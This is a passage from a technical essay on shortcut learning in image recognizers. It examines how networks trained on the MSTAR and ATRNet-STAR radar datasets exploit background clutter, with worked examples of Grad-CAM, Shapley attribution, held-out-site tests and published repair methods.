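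Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with four cells. One responds to clouds and the other to treads. In a recognizer that uses the tank, the weights might be −0.2 for clouds and 0.5 for treads. In one that uses the weather, they might be 0.5 for clouds and 0 for treads.

| Part of the image | Cloud map | Tread map | Grad-CAM, tank recognizer | Grad-CAM, weather recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
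| Upper left | 4 | 0 | −0.8, set to 0 | 2 |
| Upper right | 2 | 0 | −0.4, set to 0 | 1 |
| Lower left | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Selvaraju and colleagues used networks that produce grids of 14 by 14 cells, so the map can highlight the lower part of a tank but not a single wheel. They found that the maps were very similar to occlusion maps and took far less computation, since the method runs the network forward once and only partway back.

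Step 3 removes evidence against the class from the map. If a recognizer labels a cloudy picture "tank" because it detects no tree shadows, there is nothing to highlight, so the map may be blank or emphasize something minor.

A saliency map can also look sensible when the recognizer does not use the target. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that some popular methods produce maps much like the output of an edge detector, which does not depend on the network at all. An edge detector outlines the tank in a picture, and an engineer could take that outline as proof that the recognizer uses the tank. The paper proposed two checks. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and draws the map again. The other compares the map with that of a network trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorize the answers.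 If the map hardly changes, it cannot show what the network learned.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which gives sharper pictures, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two together. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, with experiments showing that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for that. Engineers should therefore run the checks on their own recognizer and images rather than rely on a published list of good methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same two checks to networks that both locate and name objects.

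A person still has to interpret even a faithful map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to depend on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then showed 200 people explanations from the tag and stripe networks, among others. About half of these people had trained a model before. Those who had not been told what to look for could not detect the fault with any of the explanation methods. For those who had been warned, only a method that tests for a named concept helped, and only when the cue was visible. In separate measurements, saliency maps sometimes highlighted a cue that the network did not use.

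This conflicts with the result for the wolf classifier that researchers deliberately trained to recognize snow. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes their finding that almost all participants identified the problem after seeing explanations. Much of the difference may be because snow is easy to see and name and a blurred background is not. The brightness of a whole picture is more like blur than snow, so saliency maps are poorly suited to finding the fault in the tank story. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason to hope that some explanation methods can reveal cues nobody suspected.

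*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) checks its maps more carefully than Picasso did. It uses Rong and colleagues' blended fill and measures how far its maps overlap with object outlines drawn automatically by the program SAM 2. The overlap is a doubtful measure here, because if a recognizer uses the background, an accurate map should miss the object and would score poorly. But programs that outline objects automatically make target-only tests and background swaps much easier to run than they were in 2017.

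### Dividing a score with Shapley values

An engineer can measure the background's contribution by removing it and noting how far the score falls, or by adding it to an empty image and noting how far the score rises. The two figures can differ because regions can duplicate or reinforce each other. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives a single figure by averaging the background's contribution over every order in which the regions could be added.

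Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, applied it to radar images with three regions: the target, its radar shadow and the background clutter. For region *i* out of *n* regions,

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other regions, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of regions in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the recognizer's score for the correct class when only those regions are visible. With three regions, the weight is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 when it contains one region and 1/3 when it contains two. The engineer must run the recognizer on eight versions of each image.

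Suppose the scores are as follows.

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Target | 4 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Background | 3 |
| Target and shadow | 6 |
| Target and background | 8 |
| Shadow and background | 4 |
| All three | 10 |

Adding the background raises the score by 3 when nothing else is present, by 4 when the target is present, by 3 when the shadow is, and by 4 when both are. Its Shapley value is 3/3 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 4/3 = 3.5. The same calculation gives 5 for the target and 1.5 for the shadow. The three values always add up to the difference between the score with all three present and the score with none, which is 10 here, so the background's share is 35%.

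Li and colleagues also measured how much more two regions add to the score together than separately. In this example, the target scores 4 and the background 3, but together they score 8, a gain of 1. The gain is also 1 when the shadow is visible, so the interaction is 1. A network can rely on the combination of a vehicle and its ground, which neither a background-only nor a target-only test would reveal alone.

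Li and colleagues filled the hidden regions with faint random noise, unlike any of the three regions. Black is a poor choice for radar because a radar shadow is already nearly black, so blacking it out would change almost nothing. Even with noise, seven of the eight versions are unlike the images a trained recognizer has seen, so the shares have the problem that Hooker and colleagues described. The shares also depend on region outlines that do not always match the image. A share can be negative if hiding a region raises the score, so Li and colleagues divided each value by the sum of the absolute values.

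The background share is most useful for comparing recognizers on the same images. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) uses a version with two regions, target and clutter, for such comparisons, and calls the result a rough estimate. A background share of 35% does not mean that 35% of the answers would change on different ground.

### Testing at a new site

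A test at a new site needs no masks. The engineer keeps all the images from at least one site out of training and scores the recognizer on them. If the collection covers several sites, the engineer can repeat this with each site held out in turn. The images are real, and of these tests, this one gives the score closest to what a user in the field would get.

The test reveals little about why a score falls, since a new site also brings unfamiliar terrain, light and viewing angles. A target-only test can help explain the drop. If a network trained on the target alone does better at the new site than one trained on whole images, as Shaya found after a change of scene, the background was misleading the recognizer and was not merely unfamiliar. Holding out a site also requires every class to appear at more than one site. If the trucks were only in a quarry and the tanks only in a wood, holding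 out either site would remove a class from training.

The number of sites matters more than the number of images. Ten thousand pictures from one new field give a precise score for that field, but they are still a sample of only one field. A recognizer can pass by luck if the new field resembles the old one.

### What American test rules require

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, governs operational testing of systems that contain AI, mainly those trained on labeled examples. It distinguishes four sets of data. Developers use a training set and a validation set, both from the same population. They share a third set, the test set, with the testers. It may also come from that population, so it could have the same confounds. The independent test set must share no examples with the other three, and testers must keep it from the developers. It must also include examples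 unlike the training data, to show that the system copes with changing conditions.

Testing under these rules would expose the tank network's reliance on weather if the new examples broke the link between tanks and weather. A dataset from a new site would satisfy the rules, but the manual's dataset rules do not explicitly require one. Neither those rules nor the manual's list of model tests mentions removing the target or the background, so a program could follow both without running a background-only test.

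The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier stages of testing and says that test results are hard to generalize partly because a model's output depends on its training data in complex ways. A companion guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September 2025. Neither guidebook is binding in the way the manual is. According to Jordan and Sparrow's *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks supply detail. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no new edition of the AI guidebook between February 2025 and April 2026, but it also omits the companion guidebook.

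The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office funds JATIC, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a set of open test tools that go further than the Pentagon's rules. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists one, DataEval, that looks for correlations in a dataset "that may lead to shortcut learning in models" and for differences between training data and data from the field. This check takes little effort and can run before anyone trains a network, but it works best if the photographer recorded the site, date and weather. JATIC also includes XAITK, which draws saliency maps, and NRTK, which alters images to simulate realistic changes in conditions. In November 2024, Kitware (2024), which develops both, announced a $2.2 million contract to continue the work.

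No tool on OpenTeams' list is specifically for background-only or target-only tests, though an engineer with outlines of the targets could write either test in an afternoon. Shaya recommends that researchers report the results of both beside every accuracy figure.

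## The MSTAR radar images

Most researchers who build systems to recognize military vehicles in radar images have tested them on one collection, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory gathered it between 1995 and 1997, according to *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The public release holds about 20,000 images of ten vehicles: the T62 and T72 tanks, four armored personnel carriers (BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70), the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL131 truck and the D7 bulldozer.

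Each MSTAR image is a chip, a small picture of 128 by 128 pixels cut out around one vehicle, with the vehicle in the middle. The radar could separate two reflecting points about a foot apart, and it imaged each vehicle from all sides in steps of about one degree, as Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) describe in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a survey of work on the collection.

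In the standard test, a recognizer trains on chips taken at a depression angle of 17° and then identifies the vehicles in chips taken at 15°. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar looks. The usual ten-class version has 3,671 training chips and 3,203 test chips, and networks have scored about 99% on it for several years.

That score is less impressive than it sounds. In the survey's table of image counts, the BMP2 and T72 classes each contain three individual vehicles, while the other eight classes contain one each. For those eight, the recognizer is tested on the same vehicle it trained on, seen from two degrees lower. The classes also differ in size, so a program that always answers "BMP2" gets 587 of the 3,203 test chips right, or 18%, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes.

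### What a chip shows

A radar supplies its own illumination, so its images show no sunshine or cloud shadows, and the fault in the tank story cannot occur in its original form. Each pixel records how strongly a small patch of the scene reflected the pulse back to the radar. Metal corners and flat plates return strong reflections, so a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with no color and no complete outline. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) state in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person cannot tell the vehicles apart in such images.

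The vehicle blocks the radar pulse, leaving a dark region behind it called the radar shadow. On flat ground, the shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle. A vehicle 2.3 meters high casts a shadow about 7.5 meters long at 17°, 8.6 meters at 15° and only 2.3 meters at 45°. The shadow's outline is a clue to the vehicle's shape, but *Integrating Target and Shadow Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2023) describes it as unstable because it changes so much with the angle.

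The rest of the chip is clutter, which in MSTAR means flat grassland. Li and colleagues point out that the height, thickness and moisture of the vegetation all affect how it reflects radar, so two patches of one field can differ in brightness and texture, even though a person sees much the same gray speckle in every chip.

### How the ground could identify the vehicle

Suppose a crew parks the BRDM2 on tall, damp grass and leaves it there while the aircraft flies around it, first at 17° and then at 15°. The truck stands elsewhere, on short, dry grass. Every training and test chip of the BRDM2 shows the same damp patch, so a network can identify the vehicle from the grass. Dietterich's students made the same mistake when they photographed their insects one box at a time, with one class in each box.

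Each vehicle may have been parked on its own spot, which would explain why the clutter in the training and test images matches. The collection details that would confirm this are not public, as Shaya notes.

Converting radar data to ordinary pictures can add another clue to the background. Li and colleagues describe the official conversion program, which maps each chip's values onto a scale from 0 to 255 and then raises the contrast. If the brightest point in the chip, usually on the vehicle, becomes 255, the vehicle affects the gray level of the ground. Grass with a value of 20 comes out at about 10 if the vehicle's brightest point is 500, and at about 3 if it is 2,000. A network could use this difference even if both vehicles had stood on the same spot.

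Belloni and colleagues also raise the possibility of multipath. A pulse can bounce between the vehicle and the ground before it returns, and the delayed echo lands in pixels outside the vehicle's outline. Those pixels count as clutter, but they carry information about the height of the vehicle's parts. Unlike a damp patch of grass, multipath would go with the vehicle to a new field, so a classifier that uses clutter pixels may not be relying on the background.

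### Warnings and tests from 2004 to 2023

The warnings began before convolutional networks were common in this field. Shaya traces them to two papers by the radar researcher Rolf Schumacher, one with K. Rosenbach in 2004 and one with J. Schiller in 2005. Schumacher and his colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored high on MSTAR by using background clutter that was identical in the training and test images, and they cautioned against expecting such scores in real conditions.

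The 2004 paper compared MSTAR with images of the same kinds of vehicles that the British company QinetiQ recorded in 2001. Geng and colleagues describe the British images as more realistic because the vehicles are not centered and the shadows have no sharp edges. Schumacher presented the comparison at a NATO research symposium and also belonged to a NATO group that evaluated such recognizers, so the warning was not obscure. The group brought together specialists from more than ten NATO countries and organizations, and Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues (2008) wrote up its work in *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar*.

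In 2018 M. Heiligers and A. Huizing drew Grad-CAM maps for a convolutional network that scored 97.6% on MSTAR. By Shaya's account, the maps showed that the network relied on clutter for 6 of the 10 classes. Heiligers and Huizing also trained networks on parts of the chips. A network that received only the vehicles, cut out along their outlines, scored 97.2%, almost matching the first network without any clutter. One that received only the shadows scored 77.0%.

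In the same year, *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2018) criticized the common precaution of feeding networks only the center of each chip. Cropping removes much of the clutter but not all of it, so the scores could still be higher than a user in the field would get. Shaya reports that Zhou and colleagues also trained a network on clutter alone and that it scored above 40%.

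Belloni and colleagues tested a finished network instead of training new ones. They adapted AlexNet, a network designed for photographs, to MSTAR, where it scored 98%. They then blacked out the vehicle, the shadow or the clutter in the test chips, in every combination, and ran the same network on the altered chips. The table shows the share of chips it classified correctly, over all ten classes and for four vehicles with very different results.

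| Visible in the chip | All ten | BTR70 | ZIL131 | 2S1 | ZSU23-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 100% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 29% | 97% | 5% | 4% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% | 98% | 74% | 97% | 72% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 5% | 34% | 4% | 99% |
| Vehicle only | 34% | 6% | 36% | 3% | 99% |
| Shadow only | 16% | 2% | 48% | 1% | 4% |
| Clutter only | 23% | 70% | 97% | 8% | 4% |

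Hiding the clutter lowered the network's accuracy by 65 points, almost as much as hiding the vehicle, which lowered it by 71. The network relied on the surroundings most clearly for the BTR70, identifying 70% of its chips from the clutter and 6% from the vehicle. The surroundings hardly mattered for the ZSU23-4.

The network's 97% accuracy on the ZIL131 truck from clutter alone is not necessarily stronger evidence of a background shortcut than its 70% on the BTR70. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may output "ZIL131" whenever it is uncertain, which would make it right on nearly every truck even when the input is meaningless. To tell such a default from real recognition, one would also need to know how often it labeled the other nine vehicles as ZIL131.

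The 2S1 howitzer shows another limit of the method. The network recognized 97% of these vehicles when both vehicle and clutter were visible, but at most 8% from either one alone. It may have needed the combination, or the blacked-out chips may have been too unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity probably explains a good part of the low scores, since even blacking out the shadow, which is already nearly black, lowered the overall score from 98% to 65%. Heiligers and Huizing's result also suggests this, because a network trained on vehicles without clutter scored 97.2%.

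Belloni and colleagues also slid a small black square across the chips and recorded how the score for each class changed. For the BRDM2 and the BTR70, covering part of the vehicle did less harm than covering the ground. They repeated this with a network trained without randomly shifted copies of the chips. It scored about three points lower on the test and seemed to rely more on the ground for the 2S1 and the ZIL131 as well.

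### Signal-to-clutter ratios

Li and colleagues (2023) studied what the networks used in the clutter. They trained eight networks for the standard test and used Shapley values to divide each one's score for the correct class among vehicle, shadow and clutter. The clutter's share ranged from 27% for AM-CNN, a small network designed for radar, to 50% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern network designed for photographs, for which the vehicle's share was only 27%. ConvNeXt-Tiny also had the highest test accuracy of the eight, 98.2%, so choosing a recognizer by its MSTAR accuracy would have selected the one that relied most on clutter.

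In one network, A-ConvNet, the clutter's share rose early in training and was 36% at the end. For the four classes whose vehicles were faintest relative to the ground, the vehicle's own contribution was negative, meaning that replacing the vehicle with noise raised the network's score for the correct class.

Their explanation rests on the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground:

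SCR = 20 log₁₀ (average vehicle pixel / average clutter pixel)

A vehicle four times as bright as the grass has a ratio of about 12 decibels. Li and colleagues calculated the ratio for each class and found that it varied across the ten classes in nearly the same way in the training and test chips. If the BRDM2 stands on relatively bright ground in both sets, the ground's brightness helps identify it in both.

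To test whether this was a cause, Li and colleagues gave every chip a new ratio, drawn at random between 11 and 14 decibels, by multiplying its clutter pixels by a constant. Changing a chip from 15 decibels to 12, for example, takes a constant of 10^(3/20), or about 1.41. The clutter's share of the score fell, so the ratio was part of the explanation. But multiplying all the clutter by one number leaves its texture unchanged, and the networks with the most weights still used the clutter. Li and colleagues concluded that these networks had memorized the texture of the ground.

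Geng and colleagues showed more directly that a network was using brightness. In the ready-made pictures from the official MSTAR website, the BRDM2's surroundings at a depression angle of 30° are much brighter than the 2S1's. A network trained on these pictures averaged 97.2%. When Geng and colleagues made new test pictures from the raw radar data, with the contrast balanced, the same network scored 65.3%. Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar processing rather than the missing brightness cue. A network both trained and tested on balanced pictures is a better comparison, and it averaged 88.5%. By that comparison, the brightness cue added about nine points, and it could be removed without changing the grass itself.

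### A frame of grass

Shaya repeated the clutter experiments with a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, and ran each one three times from different random starting points. He blanked a square in the center of every chip, trained a new network on the rest and tested it on chips with the same blank. He also ran some of the tests on a small network with no earlier training and on SARATR-X, which had already been trained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds.

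| Input | ConvNeXt-Small | SARATR-X | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| Central 64 × 64 pixels blank | 74.9% | – | 68.4% |
| Central 96 × 96 pixels blank | 73.3% | 79.2% | 61.8% |
| Central 112 × 112 pixels blank | – | – | 39.9% |
| Only the central 64 × 64 pixels | 98.5% | – | 78.5% |

Blanking the central 96 by 96 pixels leaves only a frame 16 pixels wide, which is 44% of the chip. ConvNeXt-Small classified about 2,350 of the 3,203 vehicles correctly from that frame.

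Multipath echoes, which bounce between the vehicle and the ground, should be strongest close to the vehicle, and any shadow that sticks out of the smaller blank should also be close to it. If these had supplied most of the information, widening the blank from 64 to 96 pixels should have lowered the network's accuracy a lot. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, little more than the variation between runs, so most of what the network used must be spread through the grass. The small network lost more accuracy as the blank grew, but even with a frame only 8 pixels wide it scored 39.9%, about twice what it would get by always answering "BMP2".

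These scores are much higher than the 23% that Belloni and colleagues measured from clutter alone, mainly because Shaya's networks, unlike Belloni's, trained on blanked chips. Zhou and colleagues also trained on clutter, so their figure of over 40% is more comparable to Shaya's, and the stronger network probably explains much of the remaining gap.

SARATR-X had seemed likely to fix the problem, since a network trained on many radar images might learn to rely on the vehicles. It scored the same as ConvNeXt-Small on whole chips and six points higher on the frame of grass. Shaya suggests that its first training, in which it learned to fill in hidden parts of radar images, may have made it good at modeling terrain, but he did not test that idea. He tried only one network of this kind.

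### Dividing the 99%

Shapley values can also divide Shaya's accuracies between background and vehicle. The two regions can be added in only two orders, so each region's value is the average of the accuracy it adds on its own and the accuracy it adds to the other region. Accuracy is 10% for guessing, 74.9% for the background alone, 98.5% for the vehicle alone and 99.1% for both.

*φ* = ½ × [(74.9 − 10) + (99.1 − 98.5)] = ½ × (64.9 + 0.6) = 32.75

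*φ*(vehicle) = ½ × [(98.5 − 10) + (99.1 − 74.9)] = ½ × (88.5 + 24.2) = 56.35

The two values add up to 89.1, the gap between guessing and the full score, and the background accounts for 37% of that gap. If guessing is replaced by always answering "BMP2", which scores 18%, the background's share is 35%.

Adding the background raises accuracy by 64.9 points when the network has nothing else, but by 0.6 points, or about 19 chips, when it already has the vehicle. Either region is nearly enough by itself, so the two mostly duplicate each other. The average gain of 32.75 points matches neither case, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that 37% of the network's accuracy comes from the grass.

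Shaya trained a separate network for each input, so the figure measures how much information about the class each region of MSTAR's images contains, not how much any one network used. The network given whole chips may have used the grass a great deal or hardly at all. Its 99.1% accuracy is compatible with both, because it leaves almost no mistakes for the grass to correct. The "vehicle" region is also a square of 64 by 64 pixels that includes some grass and shadow, so the calculation attributes a little of the surroundings' information to the vehicle.

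Li and colleagues' shares, which happen to be similar in size, do describe individual networks. In all eight of their networks, vehicle and clutter together raised the score for the correct class by more than the sum of their separate gains. Shaya's accuracies show the reverse, with a combined gain 64 points smaller than that sum. The two results are compatible. The information in the clutter is mostly redundant, but training on whole chips doesn't force a network to keep the two sources apart, so it can build features that need both.

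### Attempts to repair the recognizers

The most direct fix is to cut the vehicle out of the image and train only on that. Heiligers and Huizing did this, and Zhou and colleagues built a recognizer around it. Zhou and colleagues separated the vehicle from the clutter with a series of simple operations on the shapes of bright regions, and reported better results than earlier convolutional networks designed for the task, even after large changes in depression angle. *Integrating Target and Shadow Features for SAR Target Recognition* also keeps the shadow's outline as a black-and-white mask, because the shadow's shape, unlike its gray level, provides information about the vehicle.

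A recognizer of this kind cannot use the grass, since it never receives any. But every chip needs an accurate outline, both in training and in the field. Outlines get worse on rough or cluttered ground, so the surroundings can still cause mistakes indirectly. Many researchers have used SARBake, a ready-made set of MSTAR outlines made from three-dimensional models of the vehicles, but Li and colleagues found that some of its outlines do not quite match the images.

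Geng and colleagues replaced the grass around each vehicle, pixel by pixel, with clutter from other scenes, leaving the vehicle and its shadow in place. The MSTAR aircraft had recorded these scenes without target vehicles, and they yield 1,159 chips of roads, trees, streams, parking lots, small buildings and grass. Geng and colleagues picked 175 of the chips and divided them into separate pools for training and test images. Networks trained on the original chips did noticeably worse on the new backgrounds, with accuracy falling to between 50% and 60% by Shaya's account. Networks trained with varied backgrounds held up.

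This is the best-designed of the repairs, because the test backgrounds are real radar clutter that the network had not seen. It also needs outlines only during training. However, the pasted chips in both pools have artificial seams, so a network could learn to handle seams without learning to handle a truly new place. The replacement clutter also came from the same radar and campaign.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed a more indirect method in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*. They copy each training chip, keeping the vehicle and its shadow but replacing the clutter with blank pixels or random noise. Training then penalizes the network for any difference between the features it calculates from the two versions. For example, a feature that responds to a turret might have the value 5.0 on the original and 4.9 on the copy, while one that responds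 to damp grass drops from 3.0 to 0. The squared differences are 0.01 and 9, so the penalty has little effect on the turret feature and a large effect on the grass feature. The actual penalty also weights each group of features by its importance.

Their method doesn't need a library of real clutter because it assumes that a network unaffected by a change from grass to noise will also be unaffected by a change from grass to gravel. That is plausible, but a network could learn to ignore clutter that looks like MSTAR's grass or random noise and still be affected by a wall.

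Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) turned to the theory of causes in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*. Their method uses a formula called backdoor adjustment, which estimates the answer a network should give if the background had no connection with the vehicle:

*P*(class | do(image)) = Σ *P*(class | image, background) × *P*

The sum covers all the possible backgrounds, each weighted by how common it is in the whole collection. Suppose a blurry vehicle would have a 90% chance of being a BRDM2 on bright grass and a 30% chance on dark grass, and that half of all chips show bright grass and half show dark grass. The adjusted probability is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, whichever grass the vehicle is on. Dong and colleagues turned this idea into a penalty that engineers can add when training an ordinary network, and reported better recognition with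 every network they combined it with. They treat the background as the confounder, though strictly the common cause would be the collection plan.

Researchers usually score these repairs on the standard MSTAR test, where the grass gives correct information, so a recognizer that stops using it should score the same as before or slightly worse. A higher score may mean that the recognizer has learned the vehicles better, but only a test with different ground can show that it has stopped using the grass. Geng and colleagues ran such a test with swapped clutter, still within MSTAR, and Shaya notes that the other work on background bias had also stayed within MSTAR.

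Later work has not settled the matter. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) combines the features a network learns with features calculated from how objects scatter radar waves, which might make a recognizer rely more on the vehicle itself. But the method was designed to handle wrong labels in the training data, and its harder tests on MSTAR vary the depression angle, the version of the vehicle and the noise, but not the ground. Shaya suggests other fixes, such as dimming the background in steps during training or penalizing a network for attention outside the vehicle's box, but leaves comparing them to later studies.

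### Why researchers went on using it

Citations of MSTAR were still rising in 2020, fifteen years after the second of Schumacher's papers. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list the background among MSTAR's main flaws and note that methods can score well even when the target is absent, but they still treat it as the field's standard.

The lack of an alternative explains much of this. Making a new dataset like MSTAR requires an aircraft with an imaging radar, a set of foreign military vehicles and permission to publish the results. The substitutes were small or private. Geng and colleagues mention SAMPLE, which pairs real MSTAR chips with computer simulations of the same vehicles, but its public version has only 806 training and 539 test images. Another team simulated radar images from drawings, photographs and video but did not share them.

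MSTAR also let researchers compare a new method with the published scores of older ones, but these comparisons were less exact than they seemed. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 versions of the harder ones. Researchers also cropped the chips to different sizes, which left different amounts of grass in them. Geng and colleagues found a copy of MSTAR on a public website with blurred shadows and part of the clutter missing, so two papers that name MSTAR may have used different images.

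The harder tests, known as extended operating conditions, may have reassured people. Srinivas (2013), for example, tested the methods in *Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification* on both the standard and the extended conditions. The most common versions change the depression angle or the variant of the vehicle, add noise, hide part of the target or lower the resolution. None of these changes is meant to put the vehicle on different ground, so a recognizer could pass several of the tests partly by relying on the same grass.

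A few researchers have defended the results outright. Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), of the Fraunhofer institute for radar research in Germany, trained a network on MSTAR and examined it with Grad-CAM and two other explanation methods. They concluded that it classified by the target alone and that clutter "plays no role in it". They contrasted this with earlier work, which they summarized as finding that recognition was based only on clutter.

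Their network may well have behaved that way. Networks differ, as Li and colleagues' range of 27% to 50% shows, and even Heiligers and Huizing's network relied on clutter for only 6 of the 10 classes. But Heiligers and Huizing also used Grad-CAM, so the same method has supported opposite conclusions about two MSTAR networks. Grad-CAM maps can also easily miss a cue spread across the whole chip, such as average brightness. A finding about one network also doesn't show whether the collection contains the shortcut, and Shaya's frame of grass is direct evidence that the shortcut is available to any network trained on MSTAR.

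The tests with cut-out vehicles provide a better defense. Heiligers and Huizing reported a score of 97.2% and Shaya 98.5%, so a high score on MSTAR does not require the grass, and a method trained on accurate cut-outs gets its score from the vehicle. Such a method has shown that it can recognize mostly the same individual vehicles from an angle two degrees lower, which is a real but modest result.

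Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf also objected that the correct labels for MSTAR's test images are public, which lets researchers adjust their methods until the test score is good. Geng and colleagues report that the two called for a new benchmark with enough images and unpublished labels. Unpublished labels would stop this tuning, but the shortcut would remain if the organizers again imaged each vehicle on its own patch of ground, because the new test images would show the same grass.

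## ATRNet-STAR and the change of scene

In January 2025, researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology presented *ATRNet-STAR*, a dataset they hoped would replace MSTAR (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that more than half of the studies on recognizing targets in radar images still relied on MSTAR, where scores had stopped rising at about 99%. They also criticized its clean grass setting and the "pseudo-correlation between target and background". Some of the same researchers had earlier measured how much networks trained on MSTAR used the background clutter.

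### Forty vehicles in five places

ATRNet-STAR covers 40 civilian vehicle models: 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special-purpose vehicles. A contractor flew a drone with an imaging radar around them in a city, at a factory, on sandstone, on bare soil and in woodland, at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The radar used two frequency bands and four polarizations, which are the combinations of horizontal and vertical waves sent and received. Collecting the images took eight people six months. Liu and colleagues count 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this includes each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. He used one version of each, which left 97,375 image chips.

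As precautions against the faults of MSTAR, the team shifted each vehicle away from the center of its chip by a random amount and moved the vehicles around within the city and factory scenes. But moving the vehicles took time and money, so the team did not do it often. Many chips of a vehicle therefore still show the same piece of ground.

Liu and colleagues defined seven official classification tests, and Shaya ran his background controls on two of them. The mixed test pools the chips from all five scenes and randomly assigns 70% to training and 30% to testing. In the scene-change test, models train on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and are tested on the city, the factory and the woodland, where buildings and trees surround the vehicles. This test has 19,584 training chips and 77,791 test chips.

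Shaya again trained ConvNeXt-Small separately on whole chips, the background alone, the vehicle alone and, as a control, only the position of the mask. The table gives averages over three runs. Guessing would score 2.5%.

| Input | Mixed test | Scene-change test, unseen chips from the training scenes | Scene-change test, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
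| Vehicle only | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Mask position only | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

### Why five scenes did not remove the shortcut

The background-only score on the mixed test shows that a model could still identify the vehicle from the ground alone, even though the images came from five places instead of one field.

The random split is probably a large part of the reason. The radar records its four polarizations in the same pass, so four chips show the same vehicle on the same ground from the same direction. If the split treats each chip separately, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one of the other three chips is in the training set for any given test chip. Shaya limited training to 800 chips per vehicle, which lowers the chance to about 65%. Neighboring city images are also much alike, because their viewing directions are only 5° apart.

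Both the vehicle and the ground look much the same in these near-duplicates, so the 90.8% and 87.3% also partly measure recognition of pictures that closely resemble the training pictures.

The limit of 800 chips also explains why Shaya's 90.8% is lower than the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues reported for a larger version of ConvNeXt with all the training data. The same limit applied to all four inputs, so the comparison between them is fair.

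### What happened in new scenes

The scene change gives better evidence of whether a network trained on whole chips uses the ground, which a background-only score cannot show. Shaya tested a whole-chip network and a vehicle-only network on the same new scenes. The whole-chip network did 8 points worse, even though it had received the surroundings as well as the vehicle. If it had ignored the surroundings, the two scores would have been about the same. The vehicle-only network did better in all three places: the factory (32.5% against 23.9%), the city (30.2% against 22.2%) and the woodland (23.9% against 20.0%).

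The surroundings could have done this damage in two ways. The network may have learned to associate a sandstone texture with a certain truck, then named that truck when a similar texture appeared in the city. Or strong echoes from walls and trees, absent from the training scenes, may have disrupted the network's calculations without pointing to any particular vehicle. The network depends on the background in both cases, but only the first is a shortcut, because it uses a learned link between ground and vehicle.

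Such a link was available in the training scenes, where the background alone gave 75.6%, compared with 6.9% in new places. But adding the surroundings to the vehicle raised the score on the training scenes by only about 2 points, from 94.7% to 96.8%, and lowered it by 8 points in new scenes. Pasting vehicles from the city onto sandstone, and the reverse, could show how much of the loss comes from the shortcut and how much from unfamiliar clutter.

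Most of the fall has some other cause, since the vehicle-only network still lost 64 points when the scene changed, compared with 74 for the whole-chip network. The square around the vehicle includes some ground, which may account for part of this loss, but the vehicles themselves also look different in cluttered places. Liu and colleagues describe buildings that block the radar's view of a vehicle and trees whose echoes overlap it in the image. This overlap, called layover, occurs because the top of a tall object is closer to the radar than its base, so the top appears shifted toward the radar.

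The radar also viewed the vehicles from more directions in the city (every 5°) than in the training scenes (every 30°), so many city chips show a vehicle from a direction missing from training. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the factory images were also 30° apart and the whole-chip network scored only 2 points higher on them than on the city images.

### Which vehicles stood where

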